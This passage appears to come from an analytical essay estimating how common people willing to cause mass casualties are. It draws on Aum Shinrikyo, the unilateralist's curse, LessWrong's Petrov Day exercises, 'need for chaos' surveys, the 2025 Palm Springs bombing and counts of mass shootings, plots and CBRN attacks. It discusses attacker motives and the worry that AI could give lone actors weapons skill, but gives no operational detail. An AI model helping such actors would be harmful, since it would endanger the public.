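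On 20 March 1995 five members of Aum Shinrikyo, one of them a heart surgeon, released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, and five others served as getaway drivers. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries. Amodei gives 14 deaths and hundreds of injuries. His death count presumably includes a woman who died in 2020. The larger injury figure probably includes many people who went to hospital frightened but unharmed.

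The attack needed at least ten people on the day, besides those who had made the sarin. Asahara had years to choose his followers, cut them off from their families and test their obedience, so most of those he asked were likely to say yes. The attack almost certainly would not have happened if it had depended on ten strangers who each had a one-in-a-million chance of taking part.

Even so, at least one member apparently refused. Five days before the sarin attack, the sect left briefcases at a subway station to release botulinum toxin. The briefcases released nothing harmful, reportedly because the man responsible for filling them had a change of heart. The sect still found ten people to carry out the sarin attack.

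Organisation gave Aum money, laboratories, a division of labour and the ability to carry on after failures. It also meant that the leaders could use only experts who were believers, and that many more people might talk. If fifty people know about a plot and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of telling the police, the chance that it stays secret for five years is only about 8 per cent. Aum's leaders dealt with this risk partly by murder. They killed members who wanted to leave and, in 1989, a lawyer acting against the sect, along with his wife and baby son, but these murders also brought suspicion.

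Aum is strong evidence that a leader with murderous plans can find enough people willing to help. It also suggests that willing helpers and plenty of money were not enough to kill on the scale the leaders intended. Amodei points out that contagious agents were beyond even this group's abilities, and he worries that AI could supply the missing skill. If AI let one person do the work alone, someone like Asahara would not need to keep fifty people quiet.

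### People who mean well

A catastrophe that one person can cause doesn't require malice. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everybody and can each act alone. If they judge a bad idea separately, the one who most overestimates its benefits will decide for the whole group.

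In the paper's model, each member of a group estimates the value of an initiative, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the initiative worthwhile. The chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is one minus the survival formula for a single decision, with p now the chance of misjudging. With four members, it is about 50 per cent. In one of the paper's examples, twenty nations could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 97 per cent.

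The reasoning comes from auctions, where the winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, observes that the winner has paid more than anyone else in the auction thought the item was worth, and the others may include everyone in the world who is interested in it.

Almost nobody would mistake the destruction of civilisation for a mildly bad idea. If its true value were −5, each person would have about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of judging it to be good. But if a million people could act, there would still be a 25 per cent chance that at least one of them would. This figure depends entirely on how often people make extreme errors, and there is no reason to think that a bell curve predicts this accurately. A more realistic danger is an act with a plausible benefit and a disastrous side effect that most experts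 see but a few miss.

Such mistakes have happened. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia to shoot, reportedly remarking that a few of them "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same and had not, but one person was enough for rabbits to destroy large areas of farmland. It is harder to judge whether staff at the magazine *The Progressive* made a mistake in the late 1970s, when they pieced together how a hydrogen bomb worked and published it. Only four governments were then thought to know the mechanism. The staff believed that secrecy was keeping nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries to build the bomb.

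Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity: someone who could act alone for the common good should be less ready to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. People can follow it by holding back unless the benefits look large, or by taking a vote and abiding by the result. In a group of five, a majority vote raises k from one to three. If the initiative's true value is −1, the chance that it goes ahead falls from 58 per cent when anyone can act alone to 3 per cent when at least three must vote for it.

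Requiring everyone's consent would go too far the other way, because any one person could block a decision. In a Norse myth, the god Baldr can leave the underworld only if everything in the world weeps for him, and he has to stay because one giantess refuses. Any one permanent member of the UN Security Council can similarly veto a resolution.

Another objection is that people who defied their peers have done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, argues that such acts are usually beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might not have improved history. They suggest that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people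 in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is fair for leaks and scientific heresies, where society can survive the bad decisions and benefit from the good ones, but it is much weaker for an act that could end civilisation.

However, the principle does not prevent malicious acts, because someone who wants mass death will not wait for a vote. A group that followed the principle perfectly would still face the apocalyptic residual.

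### Taking down a website

From 2019 to 2024 the online forum LessWrong commemorated Petrov's decision with exercises in restraint, which LessWrong's *Petrov Day* lists by year. In the early ones, the organisers emailed secret codes to chosen users, any one of whom could take down the site's front page for a day.

| Year | Who had the power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 125 trusted users | The page stayed up |
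| 2020 | 270 trusted users | A user entered his code after a false message deceived him |
| 2021 | 100 users on each of two forums, able to take down each other's page | Both pages stayed up |
| 2022 | Anonymous users, with the required standing on the site falling during the day | The page went down twice, the first time because of a bug |
| 2023 | Users who got a link to overrule a poll | Somebody used the link |

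Pace (2019), in *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019*, reports that 102 logged-in users pressed the button during the 2019 exercise and 18 went on to enter a code, though none of the 18 had received a real one. Some pressed the button by accident or without knowing what it did. If the button had worked without a code, any one of the 102 users would have taken the page down.

Restraint among the holders of real codes is weak evidence about people in general. The organisers had picked users they trusted, and in 2020 they promised to publish the name of anyone who took down the page. Some users didn't see the email in time. Losing a front page for one day is also a small loss, and several users thought it was a game. The 2021 organiser counted that year as a failure even though nobody used a code, because the two forums could not find 200 people who wanted to belong to such a group (Ruby, 2021, *Petrov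 Day Retrospective*).

The later exercises changed the incentives. In 2022 people could bet on whether the page would go down, and *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2022) examines the worry that this gave them a reason to press the button. In 2023 users voted on which virtue the day should celebrate. *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (Arnold, 2024) recounts that some then received a message saying their choice was in the minority but they could impose it by clicking a link. This is closer to the unilateralist's curse than the earlier exercises were, because someone could sincerely think that clicking was for the best. In the 2019 exercise, as a commenter complained, taking down the page had no public benefit for anyone to misjudge.

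The failure in 2020 is the most useful of these results because it shows that someone without a code could take down the site by deceiving one code-holder. Somebody using the name "petrov_day_admin_account" told Chris Leong, a code-holder, that the site would go down unless at least five people entered their codes within half an hour. Leong entered his about seven minutes later.

If each of the 270 had a 1 per cent chance of falling for such a trick, sending it to all of them would fool at least one 93 per cent of the time. If the site had required codes from both members of a fixed pair, and the two had not consulted each other, the trick would have worked about 1 per cent of the time. Counting only the people who hold a dangerous capability can therefore make N too low, because anyone able to deceive one of them may be able to use that capability too.

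## How many people say they want mass harm

Bostrom's one in a million and Sotos's one in a million a year are both guesses, and an obvious way to improve on them is to ask people whether they want mass harm. In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues found that between 3 and 10 per cent of people in four countries tended to agree strongly with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". Even 3 per cent is 30,000 times Bostrom's figure. Either his guess is far too low, or agreeing with such a statement has little to do with being willing to destroy a city.

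The second explanation is much more likely, because "wanting mass harm" can mean at least five things:

1. A passing wish, such as a daydream about a disaster that wipes out humanity.
2. A considered belief that human extinction would be good.
3. A hypothetical choice, such as saying that you would press a button that killed everyone.
4. A plan to kill a great many people.
5. An act, whether or not it succeeds.

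The published surveys mostly measure wishes and beliefs. Someone can hold such a belief and refuse to hurt anybody, or carry out an attack without holding it. Asking people about their plans would be of little use, since anyone who had one would have a good reason to lie.

### People who might press the button

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) compares two worlds. In the first, nearly every citizen has access to many weapons that could destroy the world. In the second, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. The number of people with access (N) is only about four times larger in the first world, so despite its many weapons, that world is safer if the probability that each of them would destroy the world (p) is less than a quarter as large.

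To work out who would have a high p, Torres (2016) imagines in *Agential Risks* that everyone on Earth has a doomsday button. Anyone who knowingly pressed it would have to want everyone else dead and accept dying too. That rules out most states and political terrorists. North Korea and al-Qaeda don't want to disappear, and even suicide bombers usually die so that their group can live on. Permanently wrecking civilisation is a less demanding aim, because the attacker can hope to survive.

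Torres lists five kinds of agent: superintelligent machines, rogue states, religious terrorists, ecological terrorists, and "idiosyncratic" actors with private motives. A survey of the public could reach at most the last three.

Some religious groups expect the world to end and want to help bring that about. Torres's examples include Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State, whose followers expected a final battle near the Syrian town of Dabiq. Both groups thought at least some of the faithful would survive. Members of other groups have killed themselves. In March 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate did so to board a spacecraft they believed was following a comet. Torres knows of no notable group that has tried to kill everyone, including its own members.

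The clearest case among ecological extremists is James Lee, who took hostages at a Discovery Channel building in September 2010, armed with a gun and explosives. He wanted the channel to broadcast programmes against human reproduction, and had written that children were future pollution and their parents current pollution. Police shot him dead after several hours. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wanted to bring down industrial society, but the deaths that would follow were not his goal.

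The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement believes that the Earth would be better off without people, but it rejects violence and coercion. *The map of agents which may create x-risks* lists the movement with the Islamic State, among agents that are willing to end the world but lack the technology. Counting omnicidal people this way would include many harmless ones, because it treats a belief as if it were a plan.

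Torres's examples of people with private grievances include Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. They had hoped to match the Oklahoma City bombing, and if their propane bombs had worked they might have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Harris wrote in his journal that mankind should be killed and nobody should survive. Torres also cites Marvin Heemeyer, who drove an armoured bulldozer through a Colorado town for two hours in 2004 after a long zoning dispute, wrecking buildings, and then shot himself. Nobody else died. Torres asks what a man like Heemeyer would do if his grudge were against civilisation, but he is a less convincing example because his grudge was against a town.

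The 2016 list has no separate category for people who think life contains so much suffering that it would be better for it to end. They might want to end life out of pity, so a survey designed to detect hatred or resentment could miss them. The man who bombed a California fertility clinic in 2025 held roughly this view.

Torres's later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separates what such people want from why they want it. It lists four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting a global or apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Many dangerous people have only one of these goals. Someone with one of the first three could still cause extinction by mistake, for example by starting a nuclear war that caused a worse nuclear winter than they expected.

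These cases show that the motives exist, but not how common each is. Torres chose these people for being extreme and can only guess what they would have done with a button.

### The need for chaos

The researcher David Althaus, when asked, said he knew of no quantitative estimates of the number of omnicidal actors. He was more interested in people who would make the long-term future worse if they gained power, partly because he thought there were probably many more of them. He pointed out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao would not have wanted to destroy the world. He had run a few pilot surveys on how common sadism, extreme vindictiveness and the wish to create a hell are, and said he might publish them. Those attitudes overlap with omnicidal intent but are not the same, since making people suffer forever requires keeping them alive.

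The best-known published surveys of destructive attitudes have yet another purpose. In *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) studied why some people spread damaging stories about politicians of every party. They suspected a mindset they call the need for chaos, "a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of order and established structures". They expect it mainly in people who crave status and feel that society has denied it to them.

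To measure it, they asked people how far they agreed with seven statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These include the statement about burning society to the ground, "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things" and "I get a kick when natural disasters strike in foreign countries". In a sample of 1,004 American adults, the average score was 0.17 after rescaling to run from 0 to 1. In later surveys, people with higher scores were more willing to share hostile rumours about both Democrats and Republicans. The scale therefore predicts what people say they would post online, which is very different from predicting mass murder.

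Arceneaux and colleagues put the same seven statements to 12,250 people in December 2018 and January 2019, then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers.

| Country | High Chaos | Medium Chaos | Rebuilders | Low Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3% | 15% | 13% | 70% |
| United States | 5% | 17% | 10% | 69% |
| Australia | 8% | 21% | 11% | 60% |
| Canada | 10% | 16% | 8% | 66% |

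The Rebuilders want to tear down institutions and replace them, and take little pleasure in destruction for its own sake. The High Chaos group averaged about 6 out of 7 on every statement, including one about fantasising that a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. That statement comes closest to omnicide, but even someone who sincerely agrees with it is describing a daydream in which a natural disaster does the killing and some people survive.

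Many of the answers may not be sincere. The Medium Chaos group answered everything near the middle of the scale, and in Britain and America its members tended to admit that they did not take surveys seriously. Arceneaux and colleagues mostly set this group aside for that reason. The High Chaos group has a similar problem, because agreeing with any of the seven statements counts towards chaos. Somebody who clicked "agree" on every statement without reading would look very much like somebody who wants chaos.

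Petersen and colleagues tried to address this by adding two statements in favour of order, and the overall distribution of scores hardly changed. That is reassuring about the average respondent, but we can't infer from it how many of the few highest scorers had read the questions.

A newer study gives some reason to doubt the earlier surveys. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, gave a translated version to 817 people, along with an attention check and a final question about whether they had taken part seriously. At least half strongly disagreed with the fantasy about wiping out most of humanity, and the average answer was 1.6. The highest average for any participant across the seven statements was 5.29. If the High Chaos group were as common there as in Britain, where it was smallest, the sample should have included about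 25 members, many with averages around 6. German speakers may have less desire for chaos, but careless answers in the earlier surveys could also explain the difference.

The scale does measure a real attitude, since people in the German sample with higher scores were also more likely to think that political violence can be justified. The correlation was 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. But a moderately destructive outlook can be fairly common even if extremely few people are willing to kill millions.

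### Asking whether extinction would be good

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in three small online samples more directly whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither.

| Sample | People | Good | Neither | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First American sample | 185 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 68.6% |
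| Second American sample | 251 | 6.8% | 27.1% | 66.1% |
| Chinese sample | 143 | 9.1% | 21.0% | 69.9% |

The first column of percentages comes from about 42 people in total. From sampling error alone, the true figure for the first American sample could be anywhere from about 4 to 11 per cent. The choice of answers also affects the results. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, an earlier study of 183 Americans, the only choices were "bad" and "not bad", and 22 per cent chose "not bad". Judging by Coleman and colleagues' results, most of those people probably had no strong view and would have chosen "neither" if they could.

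Some people who say extinction would be good may be thinking of other animals, or of a peaceful decline in births. The study did not ask whether they would do anything to cause extinction.

Religious belief shows even more clearly that welcoming the end of the world is different from wanting to cause it. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,409 adults by the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues, in which nearly one in three expected the world to end in their lifetime. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims took a more positive view of the end than other groups, seeing it as a step towards something better. They also tended to believe that God would bring it about, so believers would not need to act. People who saw the end as good were more willing than others to support extreme measures against global threats. The researchers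 could not explain this, but people who wanted to cause a catastrophe would probably not support such measures.

None of these surveys asked people whether they would kill everyone if they could. That question would come closer to measuring the residual, but the answers would be very hard to use.

### Ten sincere answers among twenty thousand

Suppose a survey asks a million people whether they would kill everyone on Earth if they could. One person in 100,000 would and says so. Another 2 per cent say yes because they misread the question, clicked without looking or thought it was funny. The survey would get 10 sincere yeses and about 20,000 false ones, so about one yes in 2,000 would be sincere.

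If nobody meant it, 2.000 per cent would say yes instead of 2.001 per cent. Telling those results apart with reasonable confidence would take a survey of nearly 800 million people. It would also require knowing the rate of false answers to within a thousandth of a percentage point, far more precisely than anyone knows it. An ordinary survey of 1,000 people has a 99 per cent chance of including nobody who means it.

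Survey researchers often include a statement that almost nobody would agree with, and treat agreement as a sign that the respondent isn't paying attention. Almost nobody would say yes to a question about killing everyone either, so by the usual standards a yes is a reason to discard the answer.

Screening can remove many false answers, but not all of them. If attention checks removed 99 per cent of the 20,000 false answers, 200 would remain beside the 10 sincere ones, and people who are joking can pass these checks because they have read the question. Asking everybody again a month later would cut the 20,000 to 400 if each person's mistakes were independent from one round to the next, and a third round would cut them to 8. But someone who answers as a joke once may well do so again. If one person in a thousand gives the same joke answer every time, 1,000 false positives will remain however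 many times the question is repeated.

Surveys can also undercount people who want mass harm. Someone who really intends it may say no for fear of the police, and someone who would press the button in a moment of despair may say no on a good day.

These errors also distort estimates of much more common attitudes. Surveys have found that between 8 and 40 per cent of Americans support political violence, yet such violence makes up little more than 1 per cent of the country's violent hate crimes. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* reports four survey experiments with 4,904 people, which found that inattentive respondents and ambiguous questions had pushed the estimates up. Careless answers that can distort an estimate of 8 per cent would far outnumber sincere ones if only 0.001 per cent of people held the view.

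An online poll that anyone can answer is even weaker evidence. The voters select themselves, some come to argue, and often nothing stops a person from voting twice. If 50,000 people see a poll about ending all life and only five vote, two of them for yes, the result is 40 per cent in favour, but we still don't know what the other 49,995 think.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, his motives were "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology". Anti-natalists think it is wrong to bring people into existence, and pro-mortalists think it is better to be dead than alive. The department says he believed that nobody should be born without their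 consent and that non-existence is best.

The explosion destroyed the clinic's building. It injured four other people, and Bartkus was thought to be the only person killed (Hernandez, 2025, *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died*). The clinic was closed at the time, and no embryos were damaged (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*).

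Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, 32, with sending Bartkus chemicals for explosives and paying for more in the days before the attack. Ding and colleagues reported that the two had met in fringe online forums through their shared opposition to human procreation. Park stayed at Bartkus's home for two weeks from late January, and the affidavit describes the two men "running experiments" in a garage there. Records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus had researched explosives three days before Park arrived. Park flew to Europe four days after the bombing, and Poland sent him back to the United States. He died in federal custody that June, before he was tried.

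Bartkus's belief led him to plan and carry out an attack. The belief concerned everyone who might ever be born, but he attacked one building. He may have chosen the clinic as a symbol or because a building was all he could destroy, and nobody can now find out whether he would have used a more powerful weapon. If the allegations about Park are true, the internet also let two willing people find each other.

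### How many believers act

To estimate how often people with such views act, we divide the number who act by the number who hold them. If 6.5 per cent of American adults really thought extinction would be good, there would be about 17 million of them. If, for illustration, one of them committed an attack like Bartkus's each year, the rate would be one in 17 million a year. But if only one in a hundred of those survey answers reflected a serious belief, the same single attack would make the rate one in 170,000 a year. We can't tell from the surveys which rate is right.

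We do not need this fraction for attacks that people can already commit, because we can count the attacks themselves, as the FAA counts laser strikes. The fraction would be much more useful for an act that nobody can yet carry out. A person who thinks extinction would be good but sees no way to cause it has no reason to make a plan, so would not appear in any count of attacks. If the whole apocalyptic residual came from the 6.5 per cent, Bostrom's figure of one in a million would require about one in 65,000 of them to be willing to act. The survey answers would look the same if the true fraction were one in a thousand or zero.

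Counts of plots and attempts miss people who want mass harm but never act on it. But far fewer of the people they do count are joking, because a false survey answer is easy to give and has no consequences, while a plot takes time and money and may end in prison.

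## How many people attempt it

American researchers disagree about how many mass shootings their country had in 2025. The Violence Project's *Research Database* lists two. *Mass Public Shootings in America* (Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues, 2026) lists 20, all by men acting alone. The FBI designated 34 "active shooter" incidents, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026). The Gun Violence Archive had recorded 381 mass shootings by early December, according to Briefly's *Mass killings in the U.S. just hit a record low since '06*. *U.S. mass killings are down in 2025* (Boone, 2025) reports 17 mass killings over the same months, based on a database that the Associated Press and USA Today run with Northeastern University.

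Most of the difference comes from definitions. The Violence Project counts only attacks in which at least four people are shot dead in a public place. The Associated Press database includes any four intentional killings within 24 hours, even of a family at home, according to Axios' *Mass killings in U.S. fall to nearly two-decade low* (2025). The FBI counts incidents in which someone is "actively engaged in killing or attempting to kill people in a populated area", even if no one dies, according to Police Magazine's *FBI reports active shooter incidents down*. The rates below assume 340 million residents.

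| Source of the count | What qualifies | 2025 | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Violence Project | Four or more shot dead in public | 2 | 0.006 |
| Associated Press database | Four or more killed by any means, anywhere | 17 (to early December) | 0.05 |
| Schildkraut and colleagues | Several people shot in public, at random or as symbols | 20 | 0.06 |
| FBI | Killing or trying to kill people in a populated area with a gun | 34 | 0.10 |
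| Gun Violence Archive | Four or more shot, whether or not they die | 381 (to early December) | 1.1 |

Some of the worst attacks of the year are missing from at least one list. On 1 January a supporter of the Islamic State drove into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans, killing 14 people, and then shot five others. The Violence Project omits the attack because none of the people he shot died. Schildkraut and colleagues include it even though their definition excludes terrorism, but their total of 36 deaths does not count the 14 people he killed. In August an attacker shot 29 people at a Catholic school in Minneapolis. The Violence Project omits this attack because only two of them died, and Riedman, in *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*, complains that the FBI left it out as well.

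Stricter definitions of a mass shooting exclude surprisingly few deaths. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Shooting Factsheet* (2025), which uses the same definition as Schildkraut and colleagues, lists 509 shootings since 1966, with 1,728 deaths. The Violence Project, which uses a stricter definition, lists 202 shootings over roughly the same period, with 1,446 deaths.

A single year is also too short to measure the rate of events this rare. Under the definition that gives 20 shootings in 2025, there were 6 in 2024 and 16 in 2023. The Associated Press database contains 629 mass killings since 2006, or about 31 a year, so anyone who took 2025 as typical would underestimate the rate by nearly half.

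### A yearly rate per adult

The Violence Project's definition, which the Cato Institute traces to the Congressional Research Service, is the best of these for a worked estimate, because it covers public attacks that killed several people. The group lists 20 such attacks from 2022 to 2025, each with one attacker. Two of the attackers were boys of 14 and 15, which leaves 18 adults. The United States has about 265 million adults, so four years make about 1,060 million person-years:

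18 ÷ 1,060 million = 0.017 per million person-years

For one adult, that is a chance of about 1 in 59 million a year. The estimate rests on only 18 cases, so luck could have shifted it considerably. The 95 per cent range is about 1 in 100 million to 1 in 37 million.

This assumes every adult could commit a mass shooting. About a third of American adults say they own a gun. If only gun owners could commit one, p would be about 1 in 20 million for the same number of shootings.

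Sotos's guess of one in a million a year is about 60 times the rate at which adults commit mass shootings. If his guess held for mass shootings, the country would have 265 adult mass shooters a year instead of four or five. Bostrom's one in a million has no time period, so it is fairer to compare it with a lifetime rate. Over sixty years of adult life, 1 in 59 million a year comes to almost exactly one in a million. The match is a coincidence, but it makes his figure look high. It would mean that people willing to destroy civilisation are as common as people who ever commit a mass shooting in a country with plenty of guns. He could answer that someone who wants to end civilisation may see no point in a mass shooting.

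### Attackers who wanted as many deaths as possible

No database records how many people each attacker hoped to kill, so any estimate of this smaller group needs a proxy, such as the death toll. Four of the 18 adults killed ten or more people, in Buffalo, Uvalde, Monterey Park and Lewiston, which gives a rate of 1 in 265 million a year. Adding the New Orleans driver raises the rate to 1 in 212 million.

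But an attack's death toll is a poor guide to how many people the attacker meant to kill. The attacker at a Fourth of July parade in Highland Park, Illinois, shot 55 people, killing seven. A man in Colorado Springs shot 30, killing five. Each attack could have killed more than ten people if the gunman's aim had been better or the ambulances slower.

Another proxy is whether the attacker planned the attack and had no connection to the place. Five of the 18 meet both conditions, a rate of 1 in 212 million. The two proxies give similar rates, but only the Buffalo attacker is both among these five and among the four who killed ten or more. Of the other three who killed ten or more, the Uvalde attacker planned his attack, but The Violence Project classes him as an insider at the school. It found no evidence of planning by the Monterey Park and Lewiston attackers. We can't tell from either proxy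 whether any of these men would have killed a million people if he could.

### Adding foiled plots

An estimate of willingness should also include people who tried and failed, or whom the police stopped. FBI Director Kash Patel said that the bureau foiled 715 terrorist plots in the United States in 2025, according to La Opinión's *FBI asegura que frustró 715 planes terroristas en EE.UU. durante un año* (2026). He later told lawmakers that in 18 months it had stopped 1,100 people from carrying out attacks, according to IANS's *FBI stopped 1,100 potential attackers* (2026). Each claim works out to a little over 700 a year. If we add 715 to the four or five adults a year who carry out mass shootings, the rate rises from 1 in 59 million adults to about 1 in 370,000.

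That is a 160-fold increase, but it depends on a number that nobody outside the FBI can check. La Opinión points out that the bureau has not published a list of the 715 cases or explained what it counted as a plot. It also has not disclosed how many led to arrests. Some cases may have begun with a violent message on social media, while others involved people who had weapons and had chosen a date. In a Texas case, the suspect allegedly gave bomb components and money to undercover agents he believed were members of the Islamic State. He seems to have been willing, but he may never have met a real accomplice.

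Patel's examples suggest that most of the 715 were not close to becoming attacks. He said the FBI stopped four attacks in December 2025, three of them inspired by the Islamic State (Sorace, 2026, *FBI director ticks off terror threats foiled by agents*). At that rate, the FBI would stop 48 attacks a year, far fewer than 715. The bureau's Detroit office reported disrupting more than 200 specific and urgent threats in 2025, along with two plots inspired by the Islamic State. Nobody has said whether the national total includes those threats. If it had the same mix as Detroit's, about seven of the 715 would be plots.

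A count from outside the government is much lower. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism, attributes 35 incidents to an extremist ideology or a subculture of nihilistic violence. Those were 48 per cent of the total, which implies about 73 plots and attacks. The motives behind most of the others were unclear. Of the 35, 16 came from the nihilistic subcultures and 19 from ideologies in the usual sense, including six linked to the Islamic State. Counting only those 19 as terrorism would give 0.06 incidents per million residents, while counting all 73 would give 0.21.

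| Who is included | Per year | Per million adults | Yearly chance per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who shot dead ten or more | 1 | 0.004 | 1 in 265 million |
| Adults who planned an attack on an unconnected place | 1.25 | 0.005 | 1 in 212 million |
| All adults who shot dead four or more | 4.5 | 0.017 | 1 in 59 million |
| All plots and attacks in ISD's review | 73 | 0.28 | 1 in 3.6 million |
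| Shooters plus the FBI's 715 plots | 719.5 | 2.7 | 1 in 370,000 |

The last two rows count each plot as one adult, although some plots had several members and some plotters were teenagers. They also count a failed or half-formed plan the same as a massacre. If one in ten of the FBI's 715 plots would have killed four or more people, the combined rate would be about 1 in 3.5 million. Nobody knows the right fraction, and methods for counting averted attacks are still preliminary, according to Police1, a news site for police officers.

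### "Nihilistic violent extremism"

The FBI now has an official category, "nihilistic violent extremists", that sounds very much like Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Kash Patel told a Senate subcommittee that these extremists act mainly from "a hatred of society at large and a desire to bring about its collapse" (*Statement of Kash Patel*, 2026). The term first appeared in court documents in March 2025, according to the researcher Jacob Ware on a Lawfare podcast. By November 2026 the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases, up about 85 per cent that year, or one for every 230,000 US residents (IANS, *US: FBI reports 85 pc rise in 'nihilistic' extremism cases*, 2026).

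This figure greatly overstates the number of people trying to bring down civilisation, mainly because many of the cases concern "764", an online network whose members seek out children. In *Prosecuting 764*, Rottweiler, Harms and colleagues report that the FBI accuses the network of coercing minors into making sexual images, harming themselves or animals, and in some cases killing themselves. These are terrible crimes, but very few of them are attempts at mass murder. The network accounts for most of the 490 per cent rise in arrests that The Daily Wire's *FBI Sees Dramatic Increase In Arrests Of ‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’* reported for the 2025 fiscal year. In *Pre-Teen Terrorists*, Klippenstein notes that many of the suspects are minors themselves and that a 15-year-old founded the group, and he doubts that the word "terrorism" fits.

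The label is also new, so part of the growth may come from reclassification. It was first used in the case of Nikita Casap, a 17-year-old whom prosecutors accused of murdering his parents to fund an assassination of President Trump. According to Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism*, white supremacist ideology was part of his motive, so a few years earlier the FBI might have classified his case as racially motivated extremism.

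The number of investigations also depends on official attention, because more agents find more cases even if people behave no differently. Estimates of the number of investigations into the 764 network rose from more than 250 to more than 450 while the FBI was assigning all its field offices to it. The bureau reported a 171 per cent rise in arrests related to antifa, a loose left-wing movement, in the year the president designated it a terrorist organisation, according to KSL's *FBI official calls antifa biggest US threat but provides few details*.

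Finally, 1,474 is the number of cases open at one time, not the number of people who took up nihilistic violence in a year. If the typical case stayed open for three years, there would be roughly 490 new cases a year. One person can prompt several cases, one case can cover several people, and some suspects are innocent. ISD's count of 16 nihilistic plots and attacks in 2025 is a better guide to violence, and the FBI had about 92 open cases in 2026 for each one.

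### Chemical, biological and radiological attacks

Attempts with unconventional weapons are so rare that estimating their rate takes decades of worldwide data. The usual source is the Global Terrorism Database, an academic collection of violent acts and threats by non-state actors with political, economic, religious or social goals. *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents* (Santos et al., 2019) reports 292 chemical attacks among the database's 156,772 attacks from 1970 to 2015. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) reports 33 attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019.

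The world's population averaged roughly 5.5 billion over those periods. There were therefore about 0.6 terrorist attacks of all kinds per million person-years. The rate was about 0.001 for chemical attacks and 0.0001 for biological attacks, which is about one biological attack for every eight or nine billion person-years. These are rates of attacks, many of them committed by organised groups during civil wars, so they do not give the chance that a particular person will become a terrorist.

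The 33 biological attacks killed nine people and injured 806. Most of the injured were in one Oregon town, where members of a religious movement contaminated restaurant food in 1984 to keep residents from voting in a local election. They wanted to make people ill for a few days, not kill them. The count also misses many attempts. It includes only one biological attack in Japan, although Aum Shinrikyo alone made several there. Because Aum's failed attacks harmed nobody, the authorities learned of most of them only after the subway attack had exposed the sect. Other groups may have made failed attempts that were never discovered.

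Nobody outside a government has set off a nuclear weapon, and nobody is confirmed to have detonated a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Chechen separatists buried a radioactive package in a Moscow park in 1995 and told journalists where to find it. In November 2026 members of Congress asked officials about a reported Iranian plan to use a dirty bomb in Washington. Townhall's *Dirty Bombs and ICE Cold Clashes* (2026) reported that the FBI's deputy director called much of the reporting "largely aspirational". Report.az's *US intelligence says terrorist threats from Iran have increased* (2026) reported that, according to the Homeland Security secretary, the most serious threats with unconventional weapons were still mostly intentions or early preparations.

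### Means, police and the fear of punishment

The number of attacks can change a great deal while the number of people who want to kill stays the same. Chapman and colleagues (2016) counted 13 shootings that killed five or more people in Australia in the 18 years up to 1996, when the country banned rapid-fire rifles and bought back hundreds of thousands of guns, and none in the next twenty years. That drop is too large to be luck, and the number of Australians who wanted to kill is unlikely to have fallen so sharply that year. A low rate of attacks in a place where weapons are scarce may therefore be poor evidence of how many people would use one.

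Warnings from friends and relatives matter too. The Violence Project found that 47 per cent of mass shooters had told somebody about their plans, and the FBI judged that 68 per cent of the 2025 incidents involved planning. Both leave time for someone to call the police. The database includes only attackers whom nobody stopped in time, so the share of all would-be attackers who reveal their plans is probably higher.

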